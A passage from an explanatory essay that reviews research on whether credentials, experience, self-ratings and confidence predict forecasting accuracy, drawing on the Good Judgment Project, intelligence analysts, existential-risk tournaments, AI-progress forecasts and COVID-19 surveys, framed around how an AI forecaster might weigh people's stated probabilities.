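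After each year the project put its top 2%, the superforecasters, in elite teams, with five teams of 12 in the second year. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues report that the superforecasters' accuracy didn't fall back towards the average in the following year, although many psychologists would have expected their luck to run out. Some of this may be due to the new teams, since superforecasters now had other superforecasters to argue with. The researchers also wondered how well ordinary forecasters would have done if someone had told them they were super.

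Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues attribute the project's success to four things. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters gave it a roughly 10% advantage over the other research groups. Training people to avoid common errors and having them work in teams or markets each improved accuracy by about 10%. Better statistical methods for combining the forecasts added another 35% over a plain average.

### What knowledge of politics added

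The tournament also allowed a direct test of whether political knowledge makes people better forecasters. Mellers and colleagues studied 743 people outside the elite teams who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions. Each year, they took a true-or-false test on current affairs, with items such as "Azerbaijan and Armenia have formally settled their border dispute." They also took tests of intelligence and open-mindedness. The project had randomly assigned some of them to training in probability and some to teams.

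| What the researchers measured | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |

Political knowledge still helped after the researchers controlled for the other four factors. Someone one standard deviation above average in knowledge was then about 0.15 standard deviations more accurate, compared with 0.18 for intelligence. Part of the benefit came through effort, because people who knew more also updated their forecasts more often. Frequent updating correlated with accuracy more strongly than anything else measured, at 0.49.

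A correlation of 0.22 is small. If knowledge and accuracy both follow bell curves, then of two forecasters picked at random, the one with the higher knowledge score will be more accurate about 57% of the time. The true relationship is probably somewhat stronger, because the knowledge tests were short and not very reliable.

A title is probably less informative than a test score. If having a relevant title had a correlation of 0.5 with political knowledge, and predicted accuracy only because of that knowledge, its correlation with accuracy would be 0.11. Of two people, the one with the more relevant title would then be more accurate about 53.5% of the time. The 0.5 is a guess, but any realistic figure would make titles a weaker predictor of accuracy than test scores.

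The tournament can't be used to compare forecasters who have doctorates with people who left school at 16, because everyone needed at least a bachelor's degree to enter. 64% had some postgraduate training. The project recruited through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs, so its "amateurs" were highly educated people interested enough in current affairs to complete two hours of tests. Because almost everyone in the sample had credentials, differences in credentials can't explain much of the difference in accuracy.

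### Did amateurs beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

In November 2013, the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepts and other secret data. The claim spread widely. If true, it would give an AI good reason to prefer a skilled outsider's forecasts to those of an analyst with years of training and a security clearance.

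The usual source for comparing intelligence analysts with the Good Judgment Project is an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA programme manager, and his colleagues. It covers 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The analysts forecast by trading in the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal market for people with access to classified information. The market's average Brier score was 0.23. The Good Judgment Project's best method scored 0.15, about 35% lower.

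But the two sides differed in how they combined forecasts as well as in who made them. The project's method, called All Surveys Logit, polled selected participants and weighted their latest forecasts by past accuracy, expertise and psychological test results. It then extremized the combined forecast, moving it closer to 0% or 100%. The analysts' market had none of these corrections. Its price depended on whoever chose to trade, and apparently few people did. Goldstein's team also chose All Surveys Logit after seeing how about 20 methods had performed, although several others came within 2% of it.

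The Good Judgment Project ran its own prediction market, which allows a fairer comparison with the analysts' market. In *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), an article for the Institute for Progress, Leech and Yagudin put the amateurs' lead in this comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant. In their earlier review, they also note that the average for the project's forecasters was notably worse than the analysts' market. Most of the famous gap could therefore be due to the algorithm. The project's own estimate that statistical methods added 35% over a plain average supports this, though a market price isn't a plain average. Nobody has published the obvious test of polling the analysts and running their answers through the same algorithm.

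Scoring may have contributed too. Leech and Yagudin note that averaging Brier scores over the days a question is open rewards people for exaggerating when the event could end the question early. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of a coup tomorrow and no chance after that, on a question that otherwise stays open for 100 days. Tomorrow's forecast counts for the whole score if the coup happens but only a hundredth of it otherwise, so the best strategy is to say 96% on the first day and 0% from then on. The project's poll forecasters competed on this score, while both markets rewarded traders under a different rule without this flaw. Real questions are much less extreme, and nobody knows how much difference the flaw made.

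Tim Oliver, commenting on the review, objected that All Surveys Logit used thousands of regular forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters, so the study hadn't compared superforecasters with analysts. Leech and Yagudin had described it as such a comparison, as had members of the Good Judgment Project in a 2017 paper. A representative of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, confirmed that Oliver was right, and the review now refers to the project's "best-performing aggregation method" instead. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment added that most of the research in the review didn't involve superforecasters, and that the best results come from using them together with experts.

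In a separate post, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, a director and a senior vice president at Good Judgment, defended the 34.7% figure as a comparison of methods. They agreed that no data exist on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. As indirect evidence, they noted that a year later, when superforecasters had their own market, it was about as accurate as All Surveys Logit. If the same had been true in the year of Goldstein's study, a superforecaster market would have beaten the analysts' market by a wide margin. This compares two markets, but it combines results from different years and questions. They also noticed that fewer than 20% of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so his 30% may have come from other data.

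Another commenter, Christian Ruhl, pointed out that intelligence analysts specialise, while the tournament's questions covered the whole world, a problem that changing the algorithm would not fix. An expert on the Horn of Africa might have been trading on the price of the rouble. The market's results may therefore be weak evidence of how well analysts predict events in the subjects they know. Most questions also closed within months, and an analyst who understands how a regime might fall over ten years may have no advantage in predicting whether it will fall within a few months.

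Secret information sometimes helps. Leech and Yagudin mention that US intelligence called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine "notable" in early December 2021, and later "very high". Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, didn't put the probability above 50% until mid-February 2022.

Leech and Yagudin found surprisingly few studies that compare experts with skilled generalists. They think top forecasters probably have a small advantage over experts in the areas that researchers have studied. That claim is much weaker than the one in the newspapers. It also concerns forecasters with proven records, so it gives an AI no reason to prefer an unknown amateur to an unknown analyst.

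### Forecasts that analysts make at work

Analysts mainly produce written reports and trade on markets as a side activity. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared the US analysts' market with such reports and found the market more accurate. But the reports used phrases like "it is likely that", so five other analysts had to read them and guess the probabilities the writers meant. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, disputed the conclusion, noting that readers whose own forecasts were more accurate also inferred more accurate forecasts from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five. The study's results may therefore reflect the readers' forecasting skill as much as the accuracy of the reports.

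A Canadian intelligence unit avoided this problem because its analysts attached numbers to their forecasts in internal drafts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 of these forecasts, made between 2005 and 2011 by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. The analysts were experts forecasting on their own subjects, and they normally had postgraduate degrees. About 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%, and the average Brier score was 0.074 on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1. The forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's book.

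Senior analysts, who had usually spent more than four years in the unit, also forecast better than junior ones. In 95% of random pairings of an event that happened with one that didn't, senior analysts had given the higher probability to the event that happened. The figure for junior analysts was 91%. This conflicts with Tetlock's finding that experience made no difference, but there were only 15 analysts, so one or two unusually good ones could have changed the result a lot.

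If anything, the analysts were too cautious. Mandel and Barnes found that changing every 75% forecast to 90% and every 90% forecast to 100% would have improved the unit's calibration. They later studied a larger set of forecasts from intelligence reports, which gave probabilities in words. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017) again reports very good calibration and some underconfidence.

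Accountability may help explain why these experts did so much better than Tetlock's. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts were careful because they had to defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and clients. A manager reviewed each forecast, often after the analyst had consulted other specialists, so the forecasts were partly the work of a team. The questions may also have been easier. The analysts wrote their own, and in one published example they gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague to score clearly, and the main analysis excludes them. Counting them as partly right or undecided raises the average Brier score only to 0.090. But no outsiders answered the same questions, so we don't know how much of the accuracy came from expertise.

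Officials do much worse when they answer quickly and alone. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. They estimated the chance that statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most questions were about current facts, but the officials showed similar biases when they forecast events. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so they would have done better by answering 50% every time.

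| Stated probability | How often true: officials | Good Judgment Project forecasters | Online survey workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| 95% | 62% | 85% | 55% |

The survey workers, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, took the same survey as one group of officials. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters answered different questions and could look things up, so the gap between them and the officials partly reflects those differences. Friedman stresses that the officials did have knowledge. They generally gave higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. Reading about this bias for two minutes improved the average score from 0.291 to 0.274.

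The Canadian analysts and Friedman's officials might describe themselves to an AI in much the same way, but their forecasts need opposite corrections. Events that the Canadian unit rated 90% likely in its reports almost always happened, while statements that Friedman's officials were 90% sure of were true 57% of the time. An AI that knows only someone's job title can't tell which correction to make, so it should ask how the person arrived at the number and whether anyone else reviewed it. A probability that a specialist types into a chat window is probably more like a survey answer than an intelligence report.

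## In which fields does subject knowledge improve forecasts?

The Canadian analysts had to defend their numbers to their managers, while Friedman's officials didn't have to defend theirs to anyone. Psychologists who study expertise would expect this difference to matter, because they think working conditions determine whether experience improves people's predictions.

### When experience teaches people to predict

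In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau compared professions whose members judge well, such as weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters, with professions whose members judge badly, such as stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts. Physicians appeared in both groups. Shanteau thought the work itself explained most of the difference. People in the successful professions tend to judge things rather than human behaviour, they see similar cases repeatedly, and they soon find out whether they were right.

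Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came to a similar view in 2009, although Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors of intuition and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without seeming to deliberate. They agreed that expert intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough for some signs to indicate what will happen next and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. Kahneman and Klein also pointed out that professionals can be skilled at some of their tasks and not at others.

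By this standard, the ceasefire specialist has had little chance to train her intuition about when wars stop. She sees few wars end during her career, they end in different ways, and she may wait years to learn whether she was right. She has probably had much more practice at judging which official statements to believe.

American weather forecasters got much better practice, because they gave probabilities of rain every day and knew the result by the next. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that when these forecasters gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained about 70% of the time.

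Physicians did far worse in a 1981 study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead. Doctors at a clinic estimated the chance that patients with a cough had pneumonia, and X-rays then showed who did. Of the patients to whom the doctors gave a chance of 80% to 90%, only about one in five had it. The doctors presumably knew their subject as well as meteorologists know theirs, but doctors get little feedback on such estimates. They don't normally X-ray everyone who coughs, and a patient who takes antibiotics and recovers may never have had pneumonia. Missing a case is also much worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, so some doctors may have given a high number to mean "take this seriously".

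An AI that knew about this pattern could treat such a doctor's 85% as roughly 20%. The estimate needs this correction even though the doctor's credential is genuine and relevant to the question.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Most questions that people ask an AI forecaster are about events less regular than the weather. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, tested experts on some of the hardest in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports the scores for the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025.

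Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups, which was not statistically significant. If accuracy follows a bell curve in each group, a random member of the best group would beat a random member of the worst about 55% of the time.

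A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the difference between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

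Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest gap between the groups. An AI consulting these people would therefore have gained much more accuracy by combining many of their forecasts than by choosing the best group to ask.

The overall tie conceals large differences between subjects:

| Question | What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
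|---|---|---|---|
| AI score on MATH (competition problems) | Far above most forecasts | 21.4% chance | 9.3% chance |
| AI score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | Far above most forecasts | 25% chance | 7.2% chance |
| AI score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | Above most forecasts | 43.5% chance | 20.1% chance |
| AI reaches gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Did so in July 2025 | 8.6% chance | 2.3% chance |
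| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $7.50 per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.60 million | 0.32 million |

On the four AI questions, the experts assigned an average probability of 24.6% to the actual outcomes, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. The experts were further off than the superforecasters on hydrogen and carbon capture. The experts' median forecast for carbon capture was 60 times too high, while the superforecasters' was 32 times too high.

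All four AI results came about largely because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. If we count them as one and average the probabilities each group gave, the results favor the experts over the superforecasters by about 2.5 to 1. Treating them as four separate tests would make the evidence for the experts look much stronger, because multiplying the probabilities gives about 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters, a ratio of roughly 65 to 1.

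The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on the distant future to believe. It compared participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. The accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others, so an AI estimating the chance of a catastrophe this century can't settle the disagreement by siding with whoever scored best on questions from 2022 to 2025. Nobody gets feedback on the end of the century, so Kahneman and Klein's conditions give no reason to trust anyone's intuition about it either. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The experts put that at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%.

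### Forecasts of AI progress since then

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Some of its questions have already been overtaken by events:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hard programming problems solved (LiveCodeBench Pro) | Median expert: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
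| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people take | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The experts' programming forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, which used a survey that closed in December 2025. The other figures come from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The programming result is less dramatic than it looks. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so the experts were in effect predicting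 two correct answers, and the best model got eight. Still, the progress that the experts expected by 2030 took only weeks.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, compared how well several groups predicted AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Mostly, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. According to Todd, a forecaster would have done well by assuming that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months.

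The AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades famous predictions, reports worse results. In *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), only one of the five predictions with a known outcome had come true. The misses included claims by company leaders that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The two assessments are compatible because the Ledger counts a forecast that comes true a few months late as a miss, the same as one that is wrong by decades. We also can't learn much about who forecasts best from five predictions chosen because they drew attention. But Todd derived his rule from the same 18 months it describes, and nobody knows yet whether it will work for the next 18.

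Expertise in AI didn't help much in forecasting AI's progress in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey that asked when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar award. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow. Todd, who had argued in early 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that as late as the summer of 2026, the top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Those forecasters included AIs, so an AI can't assume that its own estimate corrects for the human error.

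Todd's account of his own mistakes suggests why AI progress is hard to forecast. In early 2025 two trends were plausible, a slower one from before 2024 and a faster one since, and he often chose a number halfway between them. He also underestimated how quickly scores rise once they leave the bottom of the scale, where a jump from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes and his forecasts improved. AI progress offers the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein wanted, but the trends people learn from it may change within a year or two.

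Superforecasters' views on AI have moved closer to those of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how 264 experts and superforecasters changed their views between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. They rated AI's likely importance in 2040 on a scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which closed slightly more than half of the gap. An AI that learned in 2025 to give more weight to people labeled experts on this topic would now find less difference between the groups.

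### Did the AI experts know more?

A group that always expects rapid progress will look well informed whenever progress is rapid. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts on AI expected faster progress than the superforecasters did and were more accurate. The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, but that made them less accurate. Perhaps people who choose to work on a technology tend to be optimistic about it, and AI happened to advance quickly. In LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute has also found that experts usually predict more progress than superforecasters when the two groups disagree.

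One way to separate knowledge from optimism is to compare people who all follow AI closely but expect different things from it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* makes this comparison among 421 people who forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to be able to do every human job by 2030.

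| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

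The forecasts were good, and the errors went in both directions. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher forecasts than the rest and were slightly less accurate, though the difference in accuracy could be chance. Optimism didn't improve accuracy, which suggests that the group as a whole knew something about how quickly scores were rising.

But that knowledge wasn't secret. The survey listed the current scores, and its organisers updated some of them after OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. Anyone who extended the trend from there would have had a good chance of being close. The survey also had no comparison group of outsiders, and its questions covered only one year ahead, while the earlier tournament's covered up to three.

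The same people did poorly on questions slightly further from the technology. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. This fits Kahneman and Klein's point about uneven skill, since someone who follows AI test scores every week may have no special knowledge of sales or public opinion.

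AI researchers haven't always underestimated the pace of progress. In a 2016 survey, 352 of them predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their predictions about right overall. If researchers lean towards optimism in one decade and pessimism in another, an AI can't fix their forecasts with one permanent correction.

The evidence supports giving AI experts some extra weight on how quickly AI test scores will rise, at least relative to forecasters who don't follow the field. It doesn't support giving them much extra weight on what AI will do to the economy, because almost everyone, expert or not, correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment so far. Company leaders' forecasts are harder to weight because these leaders have money at stake in what people believe about AI.

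### Forecasts of COVID-19

The early pandemic also gave subject experts few of the conditions for trained intuition. Almost none of them had lived through anything similar, and small changes in how a virus spreads produce huge differences months later. Even so, experts did better than the public in a survey that Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) describe in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*

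In April 2020, 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public each gave four forecasts for the end of the year. The researchers recruited the experts through social media and counted people as experts if they said they were epidemiologists, statisticians, mathematical modellers, virologists or clinicians. The study therefore tested much the same kind of claim that an AI receives. These are the median forecasts:

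| Question | Outcome | Experts | Most numerate quarter of the public | Whole public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

Participants also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. A well-calibrated person's ranges would contain the answer on three questions out of four, on average. The experts' ranges did so on an average of 1.8 questions, compared with 0.7 for the most numerate members of the public and 0.5 for the public as a whole. The experts were therefore badly overconfident, though less so than the public.

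The experts' lead was small on deaths. Their typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.5, compared with 3.3 for the most numerate members of the public, and by that measure the difference could have been chance. They did far better on how many infected people would die. Recchia and colleagues suggest a simple reason, which is that experts had probably seen early estimates of the fatality rate and most of the public had not. (The infection question isn't independent evidence, since the researchers calculated its answer from the deaths and the fatality rate.)

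Subject knowledge can improve a forecast even when the forecaster has no special skill at prediction. Someone who already knows a key figure, such as a disease's fatality rate, or knows where to find it, starts closer to the answer. That gives a person good reason to believe an epidemiologist over a stranger. It matters less to an AI that can find the same estimates in a few seconds. If the AI already has the fatality rate, it should give the epidemiologist extra weight only for whatever else she knows.

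In other research on the pandemic, people in relevant jobs also forecast better than the public, but still poorly. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, which used a British survey from March 2020, found that healthcare workers predicted the pandemic better than other people did but still greatly underestimated it. Disease modellers could also be overconfident. In mid-March 2020, 18 of them estimated how many American cases there would be on 29 March. The true figure, 139,061, was above the highest number that 15 of them thought possible.

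Experts have less of an advantage over practised forecasters. Recchia and colleagues cite research in which Metaculus users apparently beat infectious-disease modellers on several COVID-19 questions. But the modellers were closer on the number of American deaths by the end of 2020. In early May, their median forecast was 256,000 and the Metaculus users' was 197,000. The total was 379,705. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (2025) reviews studies that compared human forecasts with statistical and mathematical models. People generally did better than the models at predicting COVID-19 cases and worse at predicting deaths, and using only the self-declared experts didn't change either result.

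### Senior professors and exact topics

Two studies examined which social scientists forecast best. For the first, *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope ran an experiment in which online workers alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes under various incentives, such as payment or a donation to charity. Before releasing the results, they asked 208 academic experts to predict how hard people would work in each of 15 versions of the experiment.

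The academics' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts' forecasts. But full professors were no more accurate than junior ones, nor were highly cited researchers more accurate than the rest. A person's field and experience with this kind of experiment made no clear difference either. An AI that weighted the academics' forecasts by rank or citations would have added noise to the average.

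As a group, the academics came closer than non-experts to the true numbers of key presses, but they were no better at ranking the 15 versions from least to most effective. This matters to anyone who asks an AI which of several policies to choose, because that choice depends on the ranking.

In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues (2023) found an advantage for people who had studied the exact topic. They gave teams of social scientists more than three years of monthly American data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. The teams chose which measures to forecast and made a forecast for each of the 12 months from May 2020. In the first round 86 teams took part, and six months later 120 teams made new or revised forecasts.

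On average, the scientists did no better than simple statistical models, such as assuming that a measure would stay at its historical average. In the first round they also did no better than the average forecast of 802 members of the public. But scientists with expertise in the subject of the forecast were more accurate than the other scientists. Grossmann and colleagues judged expertise partly by whether team members had published peer-reviewed work on the subject. Teams also did better if their members came from several disciplines, and if they used simpler models and relied on past data.

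The study suggests that an AI should look for a close match between a person's work and the question. Publications on the exact topic being forecast were a somewhat better guide to accuracy than being a social scientist, which was a poor one. This doesn't prove that publishing on polarisation makes someone better at predicting it, because the teams chose their own topics, and those who knew a subject may also have tried harder or known that its numbers barely move from month to month. An AI could get some of the same benefit by running a simple model on the past data.

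### When a credential has gone with accuracy

A relevant profession has been most informative in comparisons between experts and ordinary members of the public, as in the COVID-19 survey and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It has been much less informative in comparisons between experts and practised forecasters, or between experts with more and less impressive titles. An AI should therefore consider who else is on the panel before deciding how much weight to give an epidemiologist's forecast.

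The credential also has to match the question closely. Tetlock's career nuclear specialists beat other experts at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, while his regional specialists had no advantage in their own regions. Even a close match may not be enough if forecasts from people with that credential lean in one direction, as the hydrogen and carbon-capture forecasts did. An AI can check for this by comparing the field's earlier forecasts with what happened.

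Credentials also help when the forecast depends on facts that specialists know and others don't. They help less if the AI can look the facts up, and more if the facts come from unpublished data or fieldwork. Credentials are more useful still when the job involves making numerical forecasts and soon learning the outcomes, as it does for meteorologists.

The "regional specialist" who gives a 70% chance of a ceasefire meets few of these conditions, judging by how she describes herself. A region is a broad subject, and she gives no sign that she forecasts for a living or knows anything the AI can't find in the news. If she had spent ten years recording when truces in this particular war began and ended, her claim would deserve more attention, and the AI could ask to see her records.

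## Which signs identify the more accurate forecasters?

If a forecaster's title is a poor guide to accuracy, an AI can use other signs, such as self-ratings, the opinion of colleagues, answers to test questions or a track record. Atanasov and Himmelstein compared several such signs in 515 members of the Good Judgment Project who forecast alone. They split each person's questions into two random halves, then checked how well each sign predicted accuracy. Accuracy scores on the two halves had a correlation of 0.74. The correlation with accuracy was 0.01 for having an advanced degree and 0.00 for self-rated expertise.

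### Rating oneself an expert

Some people consistently rated their own expertise higher than others rated theirs. People's average self-ratings on one half of the questions had a correlation of 0.97 with their averages on the other half. But this tendency didn't help identify who was more accurate.

Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) reached a similar conclusion in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, using three years of the project's data on 2,860 forecasters and 344 questions. Forecasters rated themselves from 1 to 5 on every question they answered. The wording of the scale changed each year, but the ratings were never strongly related to accuracy or calibration. Forecasters also underrated themselves on average in the second year, when the scale asked which fifth of the people answering the same question they belonged to. Accurate ratings would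 have averaged 3, but theirs averaged 2.44. An AI that gave more weight to high self-ratings would mostly have penalised modest forecasters.

Older experiments at RAND, the American research organisation that developed the Delphi method, make self-ratings look more useful. In a Delphi exercise, people give estimates privately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then estimate again. In 1964, Brown and Helmer-Hirschberg's *Improving the Reliability of Estimates Obtained from a Consensus of Experts* used participants' ratings of their own competence to compute a consensus. *The Delphi Method, III*, by Dalkey, Brown and Cochran, later examined whether self-ratings could identify more accurate subgroups. According to Dalkey and Shure's *Group Judgment Technology*, a summary of the research, selecting subgroups this way improved estimates much more than replacing face-to-face discussion with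 anonymous feedback did.

The same summary describes the correlation between one person's self-rating and accuracy as small but statistically significant. A weak sign can still be useful for choosing groups. If people who rate themselves highly are slightly more accurate on average, luck and personal quirks make the difference hard to see between two individuals. Comparing the average of ten people with high self-ratings to the average of ten with low self-ratings removes much of that noise.

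Most of the RAND questions were about facts that participants could have looked up in an almanac. Someone who has read about a subject may remember the number, so it isn't surprising that self-ratings helped. *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions* (Dalkey and Brown, 1971) tested whether self-ratings also help with forecasts. In May 1969, 151 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, made predictions about coming events. One question was how many minutes the first American to leave the lunar lander would spend on the moon's surface. The answer was 135, and the groups' estimates were typically wrong by a factor of five. Another was the highest temperature that the United States would record in September, and the groups' estimates were typically within 2%.

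The groups made smaller errors when their average self-rating was higher. The correlation between self-rating and error was −0.60 for forecasts and −0.46 for almanac questions. But Dalkey and Brown wanted a way to judge how good a group's answer to a question was. People may know that they understand the weather better than moonwalks without knowing whether they understand it better than other people do. An AI choosing between two forecasters by their self-ratings needs them to know how their understanding compares with other people's.

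The self-ratings also added little information beyond the spread of the students' estimates. The spread alone had a correlation of 0.63 with the group's error, and adding the self-ratings raised this only to 0.67. An AI that could see how much the forecasters disagreed would have gained little by asking them how much they knew.

An AI forecaster might do better to compare each person's self-ratings with that person's usual ones. A 5 may be informative from a specialist who usually rates herself 2, but not from one who rates herself 5 on everything from ceasefires to the price of copper. The published comparisons mostly pool different people's ratings, so they don't settle whether this would work.

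Self-ratings can also help determine how to correct a forecast, even if they don't show whom to believe. In a 2014 paper, Ville Satopää and colleagues modeled forecasts of 166 international events by more than 2,300 members of the Good Judgment Project. The model grouped forecasters by self-rated expertise and estimated a separate bias correction for each group's probabilities. The combined forecasts were well calibrated, including on questions not used to fit the model. However, self-ratings were only one part of the model, so its success doesn't show how much they contributed.

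Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, reviewed several decades of research on Delphi and advised organisers to choose people with relevant knowledge and weight them equally. They added that expertise seems more useful for estimating current conditions than for predicting change.

### Confidence in one answer

Being 90% sure that a particular ceasefire will hold is different from calling oneself an expert on the region, and that kind of confidence can be quite informative. Moore and colleagues measured confidence as the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome they thought most likely. Over the three years, confidence averaged 65.4% and forecasters were right 63.3% of the time. Confidence and accuracy also rose together as a question's closing date approached and more news came in.

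The forecasts were least reliable at the top of the scale:

- Outcomes that forecasters called 95% likely happened 90% of the time.
- Outcomes that they called certain happened 84% of the time.

People who claimed to be certain were right less often than people who expressed some doubt. The problem was worst soon after a question opened, when a forecaster who says 100% is assuming that nothing in the remaining months will change the outcome. An AI could reasonably lower a forecast of 100% to below 90% if the deadline is far away.

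Most people who talk to an AI haven't had the practice these forecasters had. The project reported their scores regularly, and its hour of training in probability included warnings about overconfidence. Among people who worked alone, those without the training were overconfident by 4.3 percentage points and those with it by 2.0. In teams, the training reduced overconfidence from 2.8 points to 0.7. Friedman's officials, who had no such practice, were far more overconfident.

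An AI also has to avoid counting confidence twice. A specialist who says 90% has already expressed her confidence in the number, so giving her forecast extra weight because she sounds sure uses the same evidence again. In the third year, the project asked people to rate their confidence in their forecast, instead of their expertise, on its 1-to-5 scale. This rating predicted accuracy no better than the earlier ones.

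### What colleagues think

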